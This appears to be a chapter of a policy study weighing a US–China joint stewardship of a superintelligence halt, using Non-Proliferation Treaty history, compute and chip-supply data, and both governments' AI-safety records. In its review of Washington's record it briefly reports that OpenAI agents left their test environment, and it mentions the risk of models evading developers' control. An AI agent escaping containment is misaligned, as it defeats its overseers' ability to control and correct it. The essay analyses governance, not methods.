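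The United States and China also bear responsibility because their companies are the most likely to build a dangerous superintelligence. According to Walt, *Special Responsibilities* argues similarly that the United States has a duty to act on climate change because its emissions helped cause the problem, it has the means, and it can act without impoverishing its own people. A duty of this kind does not entitle the two powers to set rules for other countries. A factory that has polluted a river ought to clean it up, and may be the only firm in town with the equipment, but that does not give it the right to set rules for the other factories.

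### The Chinese version

Chinese scholars close to the government often argue that capability brings responsibility. The most prominent is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who later founded the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she writes that China and the United States, as the two foremost countries in AI, "bear significant governance responsibilities" because their choices will shape how the technology develops. Her argument resembles Claude's and has the same limit. She adds that neither country can monopolise technological progress, and the principles she endorses for governing AI include the sovereign equality of states.

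Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, is more explicit in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection published a month after the Beijing summit. He writes that the two countries' responsibilities arise from their capabilities in innovation and industry and from their international influence. He denies that cooperation would create a "G2", the usual name for a world run by Washington and Beijing, and the measures he proposes would involve other countries. To lead by example, the two countries would invite Britain, France and Russia to affirm that humans must control nuclear weapons, take the matter to the United Nations, and look for ways of assessing AI risks that more countries could accept.

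Neither Fu Ying nor Sun claims any authority over third states. Both are writing for foreign readers, who would find a claim to joint rule alarming, and neither speaks officially for Beijing. But taken at their word, they accept the first four steps of the argument, or something close to them, but not the fifth.

In another essay, *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities*, Sun concedes that if the two countries drew other nuclear states into agreeing on principles for AI and nuclear weapons, they would in practice become "joint agenda-setters", even without a formal G2. Setting the agenda is a form of power because the two states that write the first draft decide what everyone else will spend their time trying to change. The United States and the Soviet Union set the agenda in this way in the 1960s.

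### A treaty that two rivals drafted

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons allows some states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids others to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it together while they had thousands of warheads pointed at each other.

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in a committee of eighteen nations in Geneva, which they chaired together. They had set it up by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to a history of the American arms control agency held by the State Department. From the autumn of 1966 their diplomats negotiated privately, mainly about whether the United States could share control of its nuclear weapons with NATO allies such as West Germany. On 24 August 1967 the two powers submitted separate drafts with identical texts. Both drafts left the article on inspections blank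 because the powers had not yet agreed on it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that soon afterwards the Soviet co-chairman, Alexei Roshchin, told his American counterpart that they should quickly settle inspections and security assurances between themselves. This would make the treaty easier to defend before the General Assembly.

In *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, Johnson (1967) anticipated complaints about the inequality between the five nations that had the bomb and those that did not. He thought even one nation with the bomb was too many, but he said governments now had to decide whether to keep a bad situation from getting worse, not settle the inequality. Many of the other governments thought the inequality mattered as well.

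*Disarmament and Related Matters*, the United Nations yearbook account for 1967, records that four committee members (Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland), all allies of either the United States or the Soviet Union, supported the draft without reservation. The others wanted changes. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part, gives the fullest account of what followed in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). He reports that Articles I and II, which contain the ban itself, never changed after the two powers submitted them. Almost everything the non-nuclear states won was in the rest of the treaty.

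### What the non-nuclear states won

The two powers' first drafts, in 1965, contained almost nothing on peaceful nuclear energy. Mexico did much of the work to change that. Its delegate, Jorge Castañeda, argued that countries giving up nuclear experiments for everyone's security should receive the scientific benefits of the experiments they didn't carry out. He wanted the advanced countries to be legally required to help with civilian nuclear power. In the final text of Article IV, every party has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others develop it must cooperate in doing so. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the "ransom" for the non-nuclear states' signatures was getting out of control.

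Disarmament was harder to negotiate. The August 1967 draft mentioned it only in the preamble, which was not binding. Mexico proposed an article that would oblige the nuclear states to negotiate the destruction of their stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted an article but removed the list of specific measures. Sweden got them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date" and to specify nuclear disarmament. When Romania asked for concrete steps within five years, the Soviet Union refused, saying that this would wreck cooperation on the treaty. At the end of May 1968 the Soviet Union proposed stronger wording but dropped it when the United States objected. Article VI therefore commits the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" but sets no deadline for results.

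The non-nuclear states also obtained ways to hold the nuclear states to the bargain. Article VIII required a conference after five years to review whether the treaty was achieving its purposes, and a majority of the parties could call for another every five years after that. Italy had asked for a limited term that each party could decline to renew. The final treaty ran for 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period.

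Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in non-nuclear states, and India, Brazil, Sweden, Switzerland, Nigeria and Ethiopia objected to the double standard. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to international inspectors, so that the United States would not be asking others to accept inspections it refused itself. Britain made the same offer three days later. The Soviet Union waited until 1985 and China until 1989. The inspectors visited very few of these sites because they had little money. Timerbaev thinks the offers nonetheless weakened the charge of discrimination, though his years of defending the treaty may have inclined him to that view.

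Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) and Romania asked for the treaty to include security guarantees from the nuclear states, but it contains none.

The institute's draft treaty on superintelligence is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one way, because it forbids large training runs to everybody, including the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. But the older treaty gives other states more protection against changes to the rules. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* allows amendments only if a majority of the parties approve, including every nuclear state. An amendment then binds only the parties that ratify it, a rule Romania suggested. A state can also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. When Japan ratified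 the treaty in 1976, it knew that no amendment could impose stricter duties on it without its consent. Under the superintelligence draft, a council of two could lower the training limit the year after Japan joined.

### China's objection and India's

China once argued forcefully against this kind of arrangement. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, which had not yet tested a weapon, denounced the ban as a fraud that would consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly, and called instead for the complete abolition of nuclear weapons. Fu Cong's warnings to the Security Council about "small circles" are in the same tradition.

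China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so China qualified, although it had no part in drafting the treaty and stayed out for more than two decades. It joined in 1992 as one of the five nuclear-weapon states. Its leaders may have changed their minds about the dangers of proliferation by then, but a monopoly is also less objectionable to a state that shares in it.

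India had not tested a nuclear device before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967, so the treaty would have classed it as a non-nuclear state. In 1967 India insisted that the treaty must stop the nuclear powers from making more weapons as well as stopping everyone else from acquiring them. It also backed Brazil's demand that non-nuclear states be free to develop nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The treaty met neither demand, and India never signed it. India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998.

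India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it broke no promise under it. The treaty bars its parties from supplying nuclear material to any non-nuclear state without inspections. This affects outsiders by limiting what they can buy from the parties, but it doesn't order them to do anything. The two superpowers never claimed that their duty to prevent nuclear war obliged India to disarm. If the United States and China forbade superintelligence to states that had not agreed to the ban, they would be claiming considerably more authority than Washington and Moscow did in 1968.

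The cut-off date also shows a problem with basing special status on capability. If the leading AI states get seats on the council because they lead, a third state that wants a seat has a reason to catch up. The institute's draft could encourage this, because it leaves room for such states on its council. The 1968 treaty prevented states from gaining status this way by refusing to recognise any state that first tested a bomb after 1966 as a nuclear power, however large its arsenal. But the rule looked arbitrary, and India, with more than 500 million people, had no reason to find it fair.

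### What the bargain bought, and what it cost

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine, compared with the five that President Johnson counted in 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and some countries would have found a bomb too expensive anyway. But the treaty let undecided governments renounce nuclear weapons together with their neighbours, and it provided inspectors to confirm that the neighbours were complying. By 2011 it had 188 parties, excluding North Korea, according to the summary *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011). Two rivals can evidently draft a treaty that nearly every state will accept, if they are willing to make concessions.

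The nuclear powers were slow to disarm. The arms race continued after 1968, and Timerbaev puts the combined American and Soviet arsenals at 60,000 to 80,000 warheads at the height of the Cold War in the 1980s. The two countries agreed to eliminate one class of missiles in 1987 and to make large cuts in long-range weapons in 1991. That timing fits Walt's explanation, that they were saving money and calming their relations, rather better than the idea that they were honouring Article VI. Timerbaev notes that, as of 1999, Britain, France and China had not begun negotiations.

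The non-nuclear states could complain at the review conferences but could not force the nuclear states to act. Three of the conferences (1980, 1990 and 1995) ended without a final document because the parties disagreed about whether the nuclear states had kept their commitments, above all on ending nuclear tests. The non-nuclear states had their best opportunity in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. They could have extended the treaty for a short period and made the next extension depend on progress. Instead they agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely, after the nuclear states had reaffirmed their commitment to eliminate their arsenals. A comprehensive test ban was ready for signature the next year, but it has never taken effect, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

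They agreed because most of them did not want to lose the treaty, so a threat to let it lapse would not have been very credible. Third states would be in the same position with a halt on superintelligence. If they believed the halt was keeping them alive, they would be unlikely to vote to end it because the two powers had broken a promise about sharing medicines. A promise that matters to outsiders therefore needs a penalty they would be willing to impose, such as stripping the two powers of their votes on the council while the halt continues.

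In July 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and the ban has not removed any warheads. The vote shows how many governments no longer consider the terms of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty sufficient, although nearly all of them remain in that treaty and continue to meet their own obligations under it.

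Resentment of this kind can also hinder cooperation. Timerbaev writes that disputes over disarmament sometimes made it harder to agree on additional measures against proliferation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could survive these disputes because its central rule has not needed to change since 1968. But a limit on AI training would probably have to keep falling, and each time it fell, inspectors would need more access and other states would have to give up more.

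## Capability and control of computing power as a ground

Somebody would have to enforce those falling limits, and the United States and China have most of the means to do so. Training the most capable AI models takes computing power, or compute, from enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. American and Chinese companies have most of the world's compute and nearly all of the leading models. A simple argument for a duopoly is therefore that only the United States and China can stop or permit superintelligence, so they should decide whether anyone builds it.

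The argument combines three claims:

- The two powers are necessary: no arrangement for controlling superintelligence can work without both of them.
- They are sufficient: they could make an arrangement work without anyone else's help.
- They are entitled: they may run it, and third states ought to accept their decisions.

Facts about chips and models can more or less settle the first two claims. But a defender of joint stewardship needs the third, which is about rights.

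Stopping superintelligence also takes more states than permitting it. One country can permit it for the whole world by building it, but a halt requires the cooperation of every country able to build it, and the number of such countries may grow.

### Who has the compute and the models

The best figures on compute come from Epoch AI, a research group that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

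Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but its estimated capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit), with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings can supply, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips they hold. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

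China can't easily close this gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out government money, which matters more in China, so the real gap in investment is probably smaller.

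China does much better on models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from France, Canada and Britain. The two powers are even further ahead of the rest in the size of their models, measured by training compute. A chart by Poleg, using data up to August 2026, shows that they account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

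How far China's best models trail the American ones depends on the test. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that the top Chinese model ranked 22nd in the week of 16 to 22 November on Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. But its rating was 1488 to the leader's 1527, which on the usual formula means people would prefer the leader's answer only about 56% of the time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, similarly put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record.

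Harder tests show a larger gap between American and Chinese models. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) added harder coding and scientific research tasks to its index in October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, scored 46. Artificial Analysis listed Kimi as the top open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, although Moonshot had not yet released it. Before the revision, the best model led the best open-weight one by only 3 points. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the American lead may now be larger. The harder tests are probably the better guide, since a superintelligence would have to beat people at the hardest tasks too.

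### One leader and one challenger

The United States and China are not much of a duopoly in compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, the rest of the world has about 18%, more than China, although dozens of countries share it and American companies probably own a good part of it. If a state's right to decide depended on its share of compute, the United States would have a strong claim and China a weak one.

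China's claim depends more on what it can do without American permission. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the American frontier, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Years of American export controls have slowed these companies but not stopped them. Segal calls the AI world bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*. That seems right in that China is close enough behind to ruin any halt it doesn't join, even if the imbalance in compute gives Washington the stronger negotiating position.

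The two governments don't own most of this capability either. Companies produced 91.6% of the notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI. Segal notes that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

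Washington can't assume these companies will cooperate. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. In Segal's view, the Communist Party firmly controls Chinese companies, though it has many more of them to watch.

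If possessing compute gave someone the right to decide about superintelligence, Amazon and Google would have a better claim than the American president. A government can give its companies orders, but that authority comes from law and covers only the companies and data centres under its jurisdiction. Every other government has the same authority within its own jurisdiction.

### Whether the two could stop everyone else

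Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months, which supports the claim that both powers are necessary. Newer estimates of China's lag are in the same range. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months for open-weight models, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months. On either estimate, if the United States halted and China did not, China would catch up within a year.

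But Scher and colleagues also expected a pause by the two powers alone to gain only a couple of years, which counts against the idea that the two would be enough. That estimate may be a little pessimistic, since few large models come from anywhere else. But a pause would give thousands of American and Chinese engineers a reason to move abroad and continue their work. A newcomer that caught up would only have reached the point where the two had stopped, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much further it is to superintelligence.

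They nonetheless believe that a coalition led by the two powers would be enough, because it could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. It would offer member states security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on other states. The two powers would therefore be enough only if they could make others stop as well as stopping themselves.

Inspecting third states' computing power would be a big job. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If third states have 18% of it, that is about 3 million, enough for about 300 clusters of 10,000 H100s. Running at half its rated speed, one such cluster would pass the draft treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two days. Inspectors could reach these clusters only with the host governments' consent or by force.

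Chips are also hard to track across borders. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, about five times the power capacity of the AI buildings at Horinger. A worldwide halt would need honest customs officers in places like Malaysia, because the United States can't keep its own companies' chips out of even one country that it watches closely.

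### Who else controls the supply of chips

New chips are easier to control than old ones, because only a few companies can make them. But most of those companies are in neither the United States nor China. An advanced AI chip combines a processor, which does the calculations, with stacks of fast memory that supply it with data. Making one takes several countries:

- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.
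- Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in that printing, and much of the equipment for applying them.
- In Taiwan, TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, although it began production in the United States in 2025. Nearly all advanced AI chips also go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory.
- South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

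Any of these countries could hold up production of new chips, but none could make them alone. Foreign restrictions already affect China. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from the two Korean companies, and Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled much of this supply. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. China also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect it to make its own until after 2030.

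The United States depends on others too. Nvidia designs its chips in California but needs TSMC to make them. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China supplies more than 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would have a large effect quite quickly. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the total at any moment is less than a year old. A country that lost access to new chips could keep using the ones it had, but it would fall behind within a year or two.

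It is less clear how independently the supplier countries could act. Liu and Turobov (2026) caution in *AI supply chain country report* that the location of a company's headquarters or factory does not by itself establish government control. The Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence, but ASML's machines contain American parts, and the United States claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. American companies also supply design software and factory equipment that other countries would need years to replace. The United States has used this leverage to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to join many of its restrictions on China.

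But it is easier to persuade them to stop supplying a rival than to stop supplying everyone. Under a halt on superintelligence, ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix would lose some of their best customers. Their governments might accept this to avoid a catastrophe, or might give in to American pressure. Either way, the two powers would need help from the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so they could not impose the halt alone.

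### Cheaper training and open models

Control over chips will also matter less if the computing power needed to train a given model keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Suppose that training a dangerous model in three months would take 100,000 H100s today. At that rate, it would take about 1,200 in four years and 15 in eight, and the draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 outside monitored sites.

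The trend might well slow under a halt, since researchers find many improvements by running experiments that the halt would forbid. But the trend could cause serious trouble even if it didn't last the full eight years. A project with 1,200 chips could fit in an ordinary building, and many governments and companies could afford one.

The draft treaty would also restrict research, but the two powers have much less control over that. Stanford HAI finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, and that the number moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. A ban on certain algorithms would depend as much on courts and universities in Zurich as on the American and Chinese governments.

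Open-weight models create a different problem. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, anyone can copy them, and no government can recall the copies. Users can adapt the model with further training for far less than the original cost, and it may help them do AI research. Unrestricted publication of weights was the second most common way of releasing a notable model in 2025. The two governments could forbid their own companies from publishing weights in future. Published models are currently well behind the best private ones, but the longer the governments wait, the more capable the models already in circulation will be.

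The two powers' control therefore looks temporary. It is probably greatest now, while training a frontier model still takes a data centre visible from space. That is a good reason to begin a halt early, as Scher and colleagues urge, but temporary control seems a poor basis for a lasting right to govern.

### What control of a chokepoint entitles a state to

Suppose one farmer in a valley owns the only pump strong enough to hold back a flood. Her neighbours should include her in their planning, because no plan will work without her. But owning the pump doesn't entitle her to decide whose fields to flood when the water has to go somewhere.

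The United States and China are in a weaker position than the farmer with the only pump, because they don't have sole control of computing power. None of three possible rules would give the right to run a halt to those two states alone. If the right went to every state whose cooperation a halt needs, the Netherlands and South Korea would have a claim too. If it went only to a group able to enforce a halt by itself, the two powers wouldn't qualify. If it went to whichever state had the most compute, only the United States would have it.

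Basing authority on compute would also give governments a bad incentive, because they can raise their share by keeping chips from others, as the United States does to China through export controls. Those controls may be justified on security grounds, but it would be strange if they also gave the United States a stronger claim to rule the countries it had denied chips to.

Still, capability matters to legitimacy, because an arrangement that can't enforce its rules protects nobody. If 150 governments formed a council with fair voting and it banned superintelligence, but the United States and China ignored the ban, Kenyans would be no safer than before. The council would also fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, since it would provide nothing that states couldn't get without it. A duopoly that stopped the dangerous projects would serve Kenya better, whatever its faults. Someone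 who thinks superintelligence is a few years away could reasonably care more about enforcement than about any other feature of the arrangement.

The two countries' capability and control of computing power are a convincing reason to give both a place in any arrangement, and probably a veto. They would have to shut down their own most valuable projects and do much of the policing. No one could make them carry out a decision they both rejected, so a formal veto may simply acknowledge a power they already have.

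But being able to block a decision is different from being able to make it alone. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, but together they still need four other members' votes to pass one. A council on superintelligence could require the consent of both powers and of a certain number of other states before it changed a training limit. Washington and Beijing would still enforce the limit, and the Dutch and Korean governments would have more reason to help them than if the two powers had set it on their own.

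## The two governments' record of managing AI risk as a ground

A defender of the duopoly could appeal to the two governments' conduct instead of to chips. The argument would be that governments that have handled today's AI well have earned some trust with superintelligence, just as patients trust a surgeon with a new operation partly because her earlier operations went well.

The two governments' record of managing AI risk supports joint stewardship only if the record is good and the skill behind it carries over from current models to a superintelligence. A good record must also give a government authority over other states, but it might only make that government's promises more credible. The record is short, with most of it dating from 2023 or later, and the most revealing American episodes are from the past six months.

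### What Washington has done

President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recalled the cancellation when Trump issued his own order on 2 June 2026.

That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

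The order deals with a narrow danger. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, which does not mention loss of control. The order also disclaims mandatory licensing. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House added on social media that it was not conducting "AI model oversight", which it said would chill free speech and innovation.

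Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models, without a licence. The bar covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes as the only way it could comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Export laws govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how the department stretched them to cover merely using a model.

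The reasons are hard to assess. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that officials told it verbally about one way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It says this essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its account needs checking, but the government had not published the directive when the lawyers at Just Security analysed it. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had added safeguards, while Fox Business said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

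This episode is probably the best evidence in favor of the American record, and also some of the strongest evidence against it. A halt on superintelligence would require Washington to act quickly against leading American companies, and here it did so within two weeks of promising not to license anyone. But it published no reason and followed no settled procedure, and Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to the product. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

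In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment. The US government's June order did not cover such incidents, because it concerns access to models before release and sets no rules for how companies contain them.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made new voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight in an accord with Trump, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors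 have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord does come closer to the danger that matters here, because it includes a promise about loss of control. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor the alignment of models and ensure that they don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. However, each company picks its own auditor. The White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

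### What Beijing has done

China has more binding rules than the United States. Fu Ying cites its regulations on recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content as evidence of a responsible approach. The government keeps adding to them. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration (China's internet regulator) and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions and similar services. It took effect on 15 July, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

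Most of these rules have little to do with superintelligence. Researchers who attended China's main AI conference in July found regulators still focused on information security and content control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to Beijing's idea of AI safety, parts of which are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, a rule that stops a chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen massacre is binding and strictly enforced, but it protects the Party and would do nothing to contain a system smarter than its developers.

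China addresses severe AI risks mainly through guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI but has no legal force. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank also acknowledged this risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term. If the think tank is right about the timing, the ranking is sensible. But it is an awkward position for a prospective steward, because the case for a duopoly depends on loss of control being an urgent danger.

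Official testing in China has been uneven. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that included tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". Its May 2025 update reported only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The scope may be widening again. The academy's 2026 evaluations include one of how autonomously AI writes code, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and a national standards committee has made the safety of AI agents a priority for the year.

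In February 2025 China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The association's Chinese name describes a research network. It gives foreign researchers a useful point of contact, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model.

Chinese developers publish very little about severe risks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 (3.6%), and only nine models had one by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. The figure also gives minor variants the same weight as flagship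 models and comes without an American figure for comparison, so it is better evidence of secrecy in China than of how the two countries compare.

### How outside reviewers rate the companies

The most thorough recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies against absolute standards. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. One area, existential safety, covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

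| Company | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
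| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78, about a C-, and the three Chinese ones 0.74, about a D-. Some of that gap reflects what the companies disclose, because the institute relied mostly on public documents and concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Companies also gain credit for signing the European Union's code of practice or answering the institute's survey, and only Z.ai among the Chinese three answered the survey. To limit the bias, the institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. A company that tests carefully in private may well deserve a better grade, but people in third states would have to take its word for that, so marking companies down for not disclosing seems fair when judging stewards.

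These grades do not measure how well governments manage AI risk. Mistral came last although it operates under the European Union's rules, and the institute considers the Union a leader in AI safety regulation. Most of the credit that Chinese companies earned belongs to their government, since the institute says their ratings largely reflect the regulations around them. One reviewer described leaving everything to the state as "complete passivity".

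In the United States, the better practices for managing AI risk are mostly the companies' own, and the companies can abandon them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

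Governments have begun to test models themselves. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, has assessed the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models. This work is useful, but CAISI belongs to one of the prospective stewards, so it can hardly judge the other independently.

### The same questions for both

China has binding rules for AI services offered to its own public. The US federal government relies on promises, plus export law when officials choose to use it. American states have gone further, and the Future of Life Institute lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that are in force or soon will be. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including a model evading their control. But the states would not have seats on the council, and it is hard for the federal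 government to claim their laws as part of its own record, because David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wanted to clear away "bureaucratic hurdles" from state legislatures, according to CGTN.

Both governments have done little to manage the risk of losing control of AI. American companies have promised the White House that they will monitor their models' alignment, and Chinese officials have published a framework that discusses the risk. Neither government has a national rule requiring developers to show that they can control a model before they train or deploy it.

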